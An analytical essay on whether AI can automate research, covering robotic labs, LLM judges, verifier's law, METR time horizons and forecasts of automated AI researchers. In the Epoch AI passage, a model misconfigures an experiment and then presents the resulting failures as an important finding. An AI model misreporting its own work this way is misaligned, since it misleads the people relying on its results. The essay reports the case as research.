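Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders had reasons to be harsh. They knew that an AI had written the papers, they had already answered the same questions in their own way, and they co-wrote the study. The core team is known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence, as its members acknowledge in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The team recruited collaborators with other views and wants sceptics of its position to join later tests. The collaborators thought failure more likely than not, with a median forecast of a 30% chance that the agents would earn at least a weak acceptance.

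Some of the evidence doesn't depend on the graders. Both papers broke the page limit, and the AI reviewer that saw only the finished papers never accepted one. But that reviewer had no good paper to judge, so we can't rule out that it rejects everything.

A larger gap is that nobody has given a human researcher one of these two questions with six days and $3,000. In RE-Bench, METR gave people and agents the same problems and the same number of hours. The original authors took months and used far more computing. Kirgis and colleagues reply that they asked about only one question from each paper, with budgets the authors thought sufficient, and that the agents left much of the money unspent. This makes it less likely that the limits caused the failures, but a good researcher might also have produced a rejected paper in six days. The agents also had to submit something and could not report that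 they had no answer.

The software around the models probably explains only part of the result. A bug forced OpenClaw to restart its session 14 times in one project and five times in the other, and each restart lost some of what the agent had learned. Yet the papers from both projects had much the same faults, and so did the paper from Codex, where the bug didn't arise.

Newer models could change these results more. In Prime Intellect's August test, Opus 4.8 closed 39% of the gap to the human record, while Fable 5 closed 82%. Kirgis and colleagues could not use Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Those limits might also have held it back in InnovationEval, although it still came first on NanoGPT. The team plans to repeat the evaluations with Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a larger set of papers.

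FrontierML, a newer benchmark from Synthetic Sciences, also lets agents devise their own experiments and metrics. It has 25 machine-learning research tasks and gives agents 12 hours and high-end chips. All five models in the November results fell below the target, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026).

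## Can evaluators be built for laboratory science and matters of judgement?

An AI agent studying chemistry or medicine often needs evidence that a computer cannot produce alone. Developers have tried to score such work by connecting the agent to robots that run the experiments, replacing the experiments with a simulator or learned predictor, or asking a language model to grade the work.

### Robotic laboratories

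A self-driving laboratory works like a program search, with robots in place of the `evaluate` function. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a cycle in which software chooses an experiment and translates it into instructions for the machines. The machines run it and measure the result, and the software updates its model of the problem before choosing the next experiment.

Simple experiments can be run quickly. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026), a robot mixed dyes to match a target colour spectrum. Six campaigns of 48 mixtures each took a little over 24 hours, or about five minutes per mixture. A language model found matches in fewer trials than Bayesian optimization, a standard method that fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next trial.

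Evaluation is slower in biology. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to Ginkgo Bioworks' automated laboratory in Boston. They wanted a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins by mixing DNA with the contents of broken-open bacteria and many chemicals. The score was the cost per gram of a protein that glows green, so a machine could measure the yield from the brightness.

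Each plate held 78 mixtures, with four copies of each, and had to incubate for about 20 hours. In six months the laboratory completed six rounds and tested about 29,500 mixtures. The best mixture made protein for $422 a gram and yielded 3.04 grams per litre, compared with $698 and 2.39 grams per litre for the best published recipe.

In the first plates, copies of the same mixture varied by more than 40%, a problem GPT-5 pointed out in its laboratory notes. Ginkgo's staff changed several stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, and the typical variation fell to 17%. Getting the same precision from repetition alone would have taken about 5.5 times as many copies.

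The number of rounds is harder to increase. A software evaluator that takes 100 seconds could run about 158,000 times in a row in six months. Incubation time alone would limit this laboratory to about 220 rounds, and it completed six. It partly made up for this by testing thousands of mixtures per round, but a search also needs successive rounds to build on earlier results. AlphaEvolve's 4 × 4 matrix method took 15 successive edits, but the best mathematical programs in Pelleriti's study usually took only about six, so six good rounds can achieve a lot.

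People also retested promising mixtures in small tubes, where the reaction gets more oxygen. Of the six top mixtures the paper lists, the one with the lowest cost in tubes made the least protein in the plates, at 0.29 grams per litre. A plate measurement is therefore still a proxy for performance in a tube, even though both are real experiments.

The tube tests confirm that the recipe works, but they don't show how much of the saving came from GPT-5. The $698 figure is another team's published result. Halfway through, Ginkgo's staff switched to a better DNA template, improved the bacterial extract, and gave GPT-5 web access and the paper describing the previous record. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) adds that the result covers one protein and one production system.

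### The dispute over the A-Lab

Chemists disputed the results of an earlier robotic laboratory, the A-Lab in Berkeley, California. It mixes and heats powders to make compounds that computer models predict will be stable. Chemistry World reports that in 2023 the lab's developers announced 41 new compounds from 58 attempts in 17 days.

The A-Lab checked its products by X-ray diffraction. A powder scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks, and software compares this pattern with the one expected from the target compound. But different structures can produce very similar patterns. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed the products and concluded that none was a new material. They thought many were known compounds in which two kinds of atom share the same positions at random. The predictions had put those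 atoms in a regular order, which made the compounds seem new.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues on the A-Lab team then reanalysed the patterns by hand. In their *Author Correction*, they confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and called the other four inconclusive. They also wrote that by "novel" they had meant new to their prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The paper's title, which originally ended in "novel materials", is now *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*.

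Better analysis could settle most of the argument about structure, but not the argument about novelty, which diffraction doesn't measure. Someone has to search the literature and decide whether a more orderly version of a known compound counts as a new one. Li likewise argues that a robotic laboratory can support the claim that it made a target under stated conditions, but that this doesn't make the target new or useful.

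### Making each experiment count

If experiments are slow, researchers can design the search to need fewer of them. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (Hur and Lee, 2026) proposes an agent that uses cheap, low-resolution measurements to predict expensive ones. It makes the expensive measurement only when the prediction is too uncertain.

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) reports on an agent that searched for the highest-yielding condition for making an organic dye. In a replay of stored laboratory data, the agent measured that condition on about its seventh try, while random order would have taken 14.5 tries on average. Halving the number of experiments is valuable when each one takes a day, but a laboratory is still thousands of times slower than a typical software evaluator.

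### Simulators as evaluators

A simulator removes most of the delay. In one search in *La Agente Óptima* (2026), software built a virtual porous crystal and measured its pores in about 3.7 seconds. Each candidate cost about $0.14, nearly all of it for the language model, so the agent limits the search far more than the evaluator does.

Calculations can estimate how a crystal would behave if it existed, but a search scored by them can do well by proposing crystals that nobody knows how to make. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* tests whether language models can find electrical insulators that conduct heat well, which chipmakers need to stack memory on top of processors. Quantum-mechanical calculations check the candidates. The seven models found between 1.3 and 4.0 new materials per run by this standard, but only one material had a plausible synthesis route.

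### The Little Scientist

Old experiments can also serve as an evaluator. Travis Smith did this for a genetics problem in *The Little Scientist* (2026). Proteins called transcription factors switch genes on and off by attaching to DNA at sites that share a short pattern of letters. Biologists can collect the stretches of DNA where a given protein attached, and software then has to work out the pattern.

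Smith had an AI agent write that software. For each protein, the agent's program received about 200 stretches of DNA and proposed a pattern. The score was the chance that a real stretch would match the pattern better than a decoy with its letters shuffled, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Test | Proteins | Smith's program | STREME, a standard tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled decoys | 132 | 0.842 | 0.803 |
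| Shuffled decoys, without the proteins that guided the search | 117 | 0.837 | 0.797 |
| Decoys from the human genome | 53 | 0.891 | 0.863 |

The program also ran 11 times as fast. The second row shows that it had not merely adapted to the 15 proteins the agent received feedback on. Smith also compared the patterns with a public database of known ones, and 94% had at least a loose match, compared with 87% for STREME. STREME did better on a stricter comparison, 62% to 50%. Smith ran no new laboratory experiments, so the results show that the program is good at recovering patterns from existing data, but not that it has found any unknown biology.

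The experiments also show that a proxy can fail badly. To find out which parts of the system mattered, Smith ran many more searches scored on 15 artificial proteins, then tested the resulting programs on real DNA. In one run, the score on real DNA rose from 0.816 to 0.844, then fell to 0.699, while the score on artificial data kept climbing. Some programs with near-perfect artificial scores found no pattern in real DNA. The program with the best score on real DNA, 0.882, came from a run that never scored above 0.836 on the artificial data.

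Repeated improvement wasn't the only cause. Smith also took programs that the model had written independently and picked the one with the highest artificial score. In one of two collections, choosing from more programs gave a worse result on real DNA, because the top scorer worked only on the artificial proteins.

### Anthropic's CRISPR-like enzyme system

Smith's agent had a specific target, whereas Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a more open search, in which scientists gave Claude only high-level direction. Kanchwala's *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System* (2026) reports that about 950 agents examined more than 200,000 sequences. They identified 3,500 candidate systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026)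 reports that they narrowed these to 20 for further study.

Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, writes that one agent spotted "by eye" an array of repeated DNA associated with an enzyme. The pattern was interesting because researchers also first noticed CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing, as a strange set of repeats. Laboratory tests followed, but in early October nobody yet knew what the new system does.

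A program can count repeats, so a database search can find such a candidate. Finding its function is harder, because each guess calls for a different experiment. Researchers in Japan described the CRISPR repeats in 1987, but it took until 2007 for an experiment to show that bacteria use them to resist viruses.

The finding may not have been new either. In *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Hunt (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that his team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic has said that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't access them. If Mestre is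 right about the guidance, people helped judge which candidates deserved attention.

### Ranking hypotheses in a tournament

Google's AI co-scientist uses a judge model to choose between hypotheses. A scientist describes a research goal, and several agents propose hypotheses and criticize them. A language model then compares the hypotheses in pairs and picks a winner from each pair. For the leading hypotheses, the model simulates a debate between scientists before deciding.

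The system turns these verdicts into Elo ratings, which chess players also use. Every hypothesis starts at 1,200 points. If two hypotheses have ratings A and B, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A hypothesis rated 1,300 should therefore beat one rated 1,200 about 64% of the time. After each match, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, with a larger change after an upset. Agents combine and refine the top hypotheses and enter the new versions in the tournament, which makes the process an evolutionary search with match results as the score.

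Google tested the ratings on difficult science questions with known answers, and higher-rated answers were right more often. On an open question, though, a rating shows only which hypothesis the judge prefers, and one hypothesis will rank first even if all of them are wrong. Scientists have tested some of the system's proposals, and several existing drugs it suggested for leukaemia inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. The evidence about the drugs comes from those tests, which fall well short of showing that the drugs would help patients.

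### Training against a rubric

A rubric divides a broad judgement into specific requirements. One requirement for a research plan might be a suitable control group. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel et al., 2025) used a language model to extract research goals and rubrics from published papers, then trained a model to write plans for those goals. A frozen copy of the original model graded each plan against the rubric, and the grade served as the reward.

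Machine-learning experts spent 225 hours assessing the results. They preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the goals, and approved 84% of the rubrics. So a judge no more capable than the original model could still improve it, probably because checking a plan against a rubric is easier than writing the plan.

But the experts were judging plans that nobody had carried out. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 researchers each spend more than 100 hours carrying out an idea from either a person or a language model. Once reviewers could see the results, their scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ones.

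Lange and colleagues give rubrics a smaller role. In Sakana's system, one agent writes a hypothesis and a list of requirements for testing it, and another runs the experiment. The test is complete when every requirement is met, but the system still picks the best program by its measured score, so a well-written but unsuccessful idea can't win just by meeting the requirements.

### How well do judges agree with experts?

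Agreement between language models and human judges depends heavily on what they are judging. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) compared GPT-4's choices between chatbot answers with those of people, many of them graduate students. Leaving out ties, GPT-4's choices matched the people's 85% of the time, and the people agreed with one another 81% of the time.

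Research ideas were much harder to judge. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto asked more than 100 language-processing researchers to write or review ideas. The best judge model matched the reviewers' preferences 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Newer models may do better, but the reviewers agreed with each other only 56% of the time, so it's unclear what standard a better judge should be tested against.

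Models also struggle to predict how their own work will turn out. In *The Little Scientist*, agents had to state a range for their program's score before testing it. The actual score fell within that range in 32–61% of cases, depending on the set-up, and most of the wrong predictions were too optimistic. Predictions based on measurements can help. On an antibody-design task, Yu and colleagues found that adding a statistical model of earlier results lowered the average binding energy (lower energy means stronger binding) by 18.2%, compared with letting a language model reflect on its designs.

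Optimizing against a judge makes its mistakes more important. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large model in place of human raters, trained smaller judges to imitate it, and then selected the answers that the small judges liked best. The gain according to the large model followed the formula

gain = d(α − βd)

Here α describes how much selection helps at first, β how quickly the judge's errors offset that gain, and d how far selection has moved the answers away from the model's usual ones. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β. For the best of n answers, d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n), which grows slowly with n.

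If the gain peaks when the judge picks the best of 10 answers, then by the formula, picking the best of about 740 would be no better than taking the first answer. Larger judges made fewer errors and could choose from more answers before the gain fell. The study measured agreement with another model, not with experts, so it is better evidence that the gain rises and then falls than of how large the problem is in real research.

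### What remains hard to score

Some questions are hard to score because the outcome takes years to appear. Researchers often measure something sooner instead, which can be dangerous. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, expecting this to prevent deaths. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but in a large trial, 63 of 755 patients on two of the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. A search that optimized heart rhythm would have selected those drugs. Faster robots wouldn't have exposed the error, because researchers still had to wait to find out which patients survived.

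In other cases, researchers can observe the outcome but can't isolate its cause. If a central bank raises interest rates and inflation falls, there is no copy of the economy in which rates stayed the same. Economists can look for similar countries that made different choices or use models to simulate the alternative, but both methods depend on assumptions that can't be tested against the outcome. Waiting longer doesn't help much, because more causes then affect the outcome.

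People sometimes disagree about what a good outcome is, as the two departments in Simon's Milwaukee study did. An evaluator could score each proposal by both departments' standards, which might reveal a compromise that neither had noticed. But someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each standard.

The answers to the remaining questions change the standard used to judge them. In 2005, astronomers announced the discovery of Eris, an object beyond Neptune that seemed to be larger than Pluto. By the usage of the time, it had a good claim to be the tenth planet. But the discovery led astronomers to adopt a formal definition of "planet" the next year, and neither Eris nor Pluto met it. A program rewarded for finding planets would have counted Eris as a success and kept searching under the old standard.

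## Does AI progress cluster where answers can be checked by machine?

Many AI researchers expect AI to improve fastest at tasks like proving and programming, because a machine can check a proof or time a program but can't settle a question like what should count as a planet. Results so far mostly fit that expectation, but coding and mathematics could be ahead for other reasons, and some of the gap may come from how people measure it.

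### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei gave the idea its best-known form. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei starts from the gap between finding and checking. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve and moments to check. For other tasks the gap runs the opposite way: anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it is healthy. Verifier's law holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei lists five properties that matter:

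1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. A computer can check many solutions at once.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem that has all five properties. People can give a task more of these properties by preparing materials in advance, such as an answer key or a thorough set of tests.

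"Proportional" is a figure of speech, since nobody has a unit for either quantity. "Solvable" also allows exceptions. A laptop could instantly check the factors of a six-hundred-digit number, but no published method can find them on an ordinary computer. The check is pass or fail, so it lacks the fifth property, a graded score. Wei points out that averaging pass-or-fail results over many problems produces such a score. That helps train a model, which can succeed on easy problems first, but it doesn't help a search for the factors of one particular number.

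Andrej Karpathy reached a similar view in November 2025 by asking how far an AI can practise a task. Practice requires an environment that is resettable, so that the AI can start again; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that a program can score each one. Wei's list doesn't include resetting. A coding agent can restore the old files after a mistake, but a negotiator who offends a supplier can't start again with the same supplier, even if the final price is easy to score.

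Behind both versions is an argument with three premises:

1. AI systems improve mainly by trial and selection, in training or in search.
2. Selection needs a score that is cheap and faithful.
3. Fields differ in how much of their work has such a score.

The first premise is doubtful for abilities that models acquired by imitation. Language models learned to write a decent letter by predicting text, without anyone grading the letters. Prediction also has an automatic score, but it measures resemblance to existing writing. A more defensible premise is that imitation brings a model roughly to the level of its examples, and that going well beyond them requires selection.

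The second premise is too strong. Training against rubrics improved research plans even though the judge was no more capable than the original model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's results suggest that such gains eventually run out, so an imperfect score may limit progress without preventing it.

Few fields are entirely checkable or entirely uncheckable. *Rethinking verifiability* points out that parts of a problem may be checkable when the whole isn't, and that an agent can create its own checks as it works. An agent writing a market report can't verify its recommendation, but it can verify its arithmetic and confirm that each document it cites exists. Simon gives a similar account of architects, who can test a heating system without having a test for a good house.

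### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measure of AI progress comes from giving models a large set of tasks that people have also done. The difficulty of a task is the time that people needed for it. As *How to game the METR plot* explains, METR then fits a curve relating task length to the chance of success. One way to write the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time. With a horizon of 8 hours and b equal to 0.86, a model would succeed on 80% of tasks that take people 1.6 hours and on 28% of tasks that take them 24. The horizon measures difficulty and not how long the model works.

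On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, roughly a tenfold increase each year. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models were weaker at judgement when they had no clear, fast feedback.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the judgement tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. This test is more directly relevant to research than the other, because designing an evaluation is a form of problem formulation. In the other test, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This result is harder to interpret because no program can measure how good a philosophical argument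 is. The standard has to come from people, so a model could lose marks for an unusual but defensible verdict.

METR (2026) had noticed a similar weakness in Claude Mythos 5 in June. When METR tested it on 38 of its hardest software tasks, Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. But on a separate, more open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

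### Tests on real work

Hong and colleagues found a similar pattern when Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's tasks. The leading models, which met 65% of the criteria on average, did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. For instance, GPT-6 Astra gave the models under test too few tokens in a pilot experiment, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to copy but still produced a cluttered chart.

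The same contrast appears at OpenAI. According to Newsroom America, the company's models did worse on tasks its employees had assigned than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original set. The comparison comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026).

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such company data with projections from benchmarks. Naam's reconstruction gives the leading models a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work, which implies an estimate of about 12 minutes. The ratio falls to 33 when the same models are compared on both measures.

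An 80% horizon of twelve minutes seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's report that agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Both figures can be right if many failures have little to do with length, as when an agent lacks information that a colleague would have. Some requests may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. A few bad requests can lower the 80% horizon a lot, so a ratio of 33 probably exaggerates the difference in ability.

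### METR's assessment of Anthropic

If AI is good at the checkable parts of AI research, it might already be speeding that research up. METR investigated this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true speedup were around 1.3 or 3 times.

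The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including unreleased models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

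The figure for models from all developers was 1.4. METR suggested that the difference may arise because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. In the first case, some of Anthropic's apparent acceleration would be an artefact of the index.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. METR tentatively estimated that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Readers can't check that estimate because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers.

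The assessment provides little evidence about whether progress is uneven. AECI is built from benchmarks, so it mostly reflects tasks with clear answers, and METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks. AECI might look much the same if the models' judgement had improved just as quickly, or hadn't improved at all.

### Progress where people keep score

That limitation raises an objection to the whole argument. Wei supports verifier's law by noting that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved them. But Wei also writes that benchmarks without the first four properties struggle to become popular. If researchers mainly build tests that a program can grade, nearly all recorded progress will be on checkable tasks, however much AI improves at other tasks. Naam makes the same criticism of forecasts based on benchmarks.

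*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tested whether task features chosen in advance predicted AI's success on METR's earlier task set, and mostly failed to find a pattern. Only one feature, whether known approaches were enough, had a significant effect in the expected direction, and that result was borderline on a single measure. The author still believes that AI's abilities are uneven. All the tasks were software tasks that a program could grade, so the set may have been too uniform to reveal this unevenness, just as height may seem unimportant if you study only professional basketball players.

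Selective measurement can't easily explain Epoch's results, because people set the standard for the open-ended tasks as well as for coding. But those results come from one organization at one time and don't show whether the gap is growing. In a better test, experts would grade both kinds of work from several generations of models, without knowing which model produced each piece. If measurement were the whole explanation, the two sets of grades would rise together.

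### More data and more money

Coding also has advantages unrelated to machine checking. The internet holds vast amounts of public code, and AI companies employ thousands of people who write code, can tell when a model does it badly, and use coding models heavily themselves. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers run up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents.

Targeted training can look like general progress. *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR's earlier task set had only 14 tasks of the lengths that mattered most for the leading models at the time. A developer could collect similar prompts about cybersecurity and machine learning, train on them, and noticeably improve its result by completing one or two more tasks.

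Data can't be the full explanation, though, because a system with a reliable check can generate its own training data. AlphaProof did this when people had written very little Lean compared with ordinary code or prose. Prose is the most plentiful training data, but models still aren't as good at judging an argument as they are at tasks a machine can check.

The effect of money is harder to separate from that of checkability, since companies may invest in coding partly because they can see whether the investment is working. One useful test is to compare programming in an obscure language, which can be checked by machine but has few customers, with legal strategy, which has wealthy customers but can't be checked that way. Faster improvement at the obscure language would support verifier's law, unless it was just a by-product of training on popular languages.

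### Skills that carry over

By-products of this kind could also make the pattern temporary. *Rethinking verifiability* distinguishes problems that a program can check from problems that are only related to checkable ones. For example, people can train a model on competition problems with known answers, then use it on an open problem. If planning, noticing errors and abandoning bad ideas are general skills, a model could learn them from mathematics and apply them to evaluation design.

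AI models show some sign of improving at evaluation design. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are what METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year ago were "clearly below" it. METR's staff still found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

Nobody outside the companies can tell whether this improvement came from checkable tasks. Developers also train models on human feedback, and they may have trained them directly on research judgement. A company could find out by training a model further on mathematics and code alone, then having experts compare the evaluations it designs before and after. If the designs improved, the training would have transferred to open-ended work. That would be compatible with the first two premises, since selection on checkable tasks would still be driving the improvement, but it would mean that open-ended work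 lags behind rather than being left out.

### Partial progress that looks like none

Slow improvement can also be invisible when a task has a high bar. Suppose a research project succeeds only if 20 independent decisions are all correct:

| Chance that each decision is correct | Chance that all 20 are correct |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

If the error rate fell from 20% to 10%, nearly nine projects in ten would still fail. Someone who counted only successful projects might conclude that AI had no research judgement, even if it was close to becoming useful.

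Epoch's test shows how the choice of tasks can hide progress. Its staff would have rejected or revised every piece of work in the final test, despite the 65% average. But Hong and colleagues had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The published average therefore leaves out a success, and a test that keeps dropping tasks as models master them will understate progress. The shadow evaluations and InnovationEval have a related limitation, because a single round of rejections can't show whether earlier models would have done worse.

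A high bar for success doesn't explain why checkable tasks are ahead, because one mistake can ruin a program as well as a study. But an agent can use a test suite to detect when its program has failed. If an agent gets each of 20 decisions right 90% of the time, it has a 12% chance of getting them all right in one attempt and a 48% chance of doing so at least once in five independent attempts. With a checker, it can identify a successful attempt and submit it. Without one, it has to choose among the five blindly, so its chance of submitting a success stays at 12%.

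This advantage arises when people use a model, so it exists even if training on checkable tasks gave the model no special skill. Researchers could measure it by giving an agent the same coding tasks with and without access to the tests. If hiding the tests removed most of the gap between coding and open-ended work, better ways to check work in progress might help more than further training.

### Forecasting

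Forecasting is a useful test of verifier's law because its scores are exact but slow to arrive. The Brier score, a common scoring rule, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% receives an average penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.22 for a forecast of 60% and 0.30 for a forecast of 100%. No forecast does better on average than the true probability, so the score rewards what people want from a forecaster. The forecasting site Metaculus uses a different formula with the same property.

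But a single outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. If every event had a 70% chance, it would take about 340 independent questions before the lead of a forecaster who always said 70% over one who always said 60% was twice its standard error. If each question took three months to resolve, a search could run only four rounds a year. By Wei's second property, forecasting should be hard for AI.

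AI has nevertheless improved quickly at forecasting. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines and which no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, after leading by 20 in spring 2025.

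One possible explanation for the bots' improvement is that developers tested them on past questions. A developer can ask a model about events that happened after its training data ended, hide the news from it, and score the answers immediately because the outcomes are already known. An archive of thousands of resolved questions therefore removes the wait for results. If the bots improved this way, a large stock of checked answers matters more for progress on a task than being able to check each new answer quickly.

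General progress in language models could also explain better forecasting. A bot can use an ordinary language model to search for news and weigh the evidence, and such a bot would forecast better as general models improved, even without special training. Comparing models trained to forecast with untrained models of the same generation would help to separate the two explanations. So would testing them on questions with no archive of similar cases, such as the long-term effects of a new technology.

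Forecasting contests also don't test part of the judgement that research requires, because someone else has already chosen the question and defined exactly what counts as a yes. A company that wants to know whether to enter a new market has to work out which questions to ask before a bot can forecast the answers.

### How far can faster checking speed up research?

Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 70 are checkable work and 30 are choosing directions, interpreting results and waiting. If AI makes the checkable work 100 times faster, it takes 0.7 days. The project still takes 30.7 days, so the whole is only about 3.3 times faster. This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who was writing about the limits of parallel computing. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, then

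overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

In the 70% row, going from a tenfold speed-up to instant completion adds little. Moving down a row adds much more, so the limit depends mostly on how much of the work AI can take over.

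The law assumes that the remaining 30 days stay fixed, but they could shrink or grow. Researchers could replace some slow judgement with fast work, for instance by running all 50 candidate experiments instead of debating which one to run. Fast work can also create slow work, as mathematicians discovered when they received a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a model that allows this kind of replacement. It works backwards from METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled. Progress comes from better methods and from more training compute. If each used to contribute one unit a year and compute still does, doubling the total from two to four requires methods to contribute three, a threefold increase. Cotra allows for a twofold to threefold increase.

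Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that progress on methods grows with the square root of each. Tripling progress without more computing then takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times. Cotra's rough estimate for the present is ten times, because researchers use up the easy ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

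A tenfold increase is hard to explain by checkable work alone. If researchers had to do their tasks in fixed proportions, Amdahl's law would require AI to speed up at least 90% of their labour, and if it sped up only 90%, that work would have to become instantaneous. So AI may already be helping with much of the judgement, or researchers may be replacing judgement with large numbers of experiments. The estimate could also be too high, since it relies on a simple model, an index of benchmarks and redacted evidence about what caused the acceleration.

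Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect the gains to spread. After METR's assessment, they all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human ones. One of their methods extrapolates "research taste", or skill at choosing what to investigate, and gives a date of July or September 2027. That method assumes that taste will keep improving with AI's other abilities, which the evidence on judgement leaves uncertain. Their other simple methods, including extrapolations of Anthropic's automation levels and its staff's reported productivity, give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

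OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company already had an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. People still set priorities and judged which ideas to pursue, and OpenAI expected overall progress to grow more slowly than the amount of code written and the number of experiments run.

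Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that capabilities will keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks, and they don't assume that automation leads to superintelligence. A widening gap alone doesn't refute the faster forecasts. If AI improved tenfold a year on checkable tasks and threefold on open-ended ones, the gap would grow every year even as AI improved rapidly on both.

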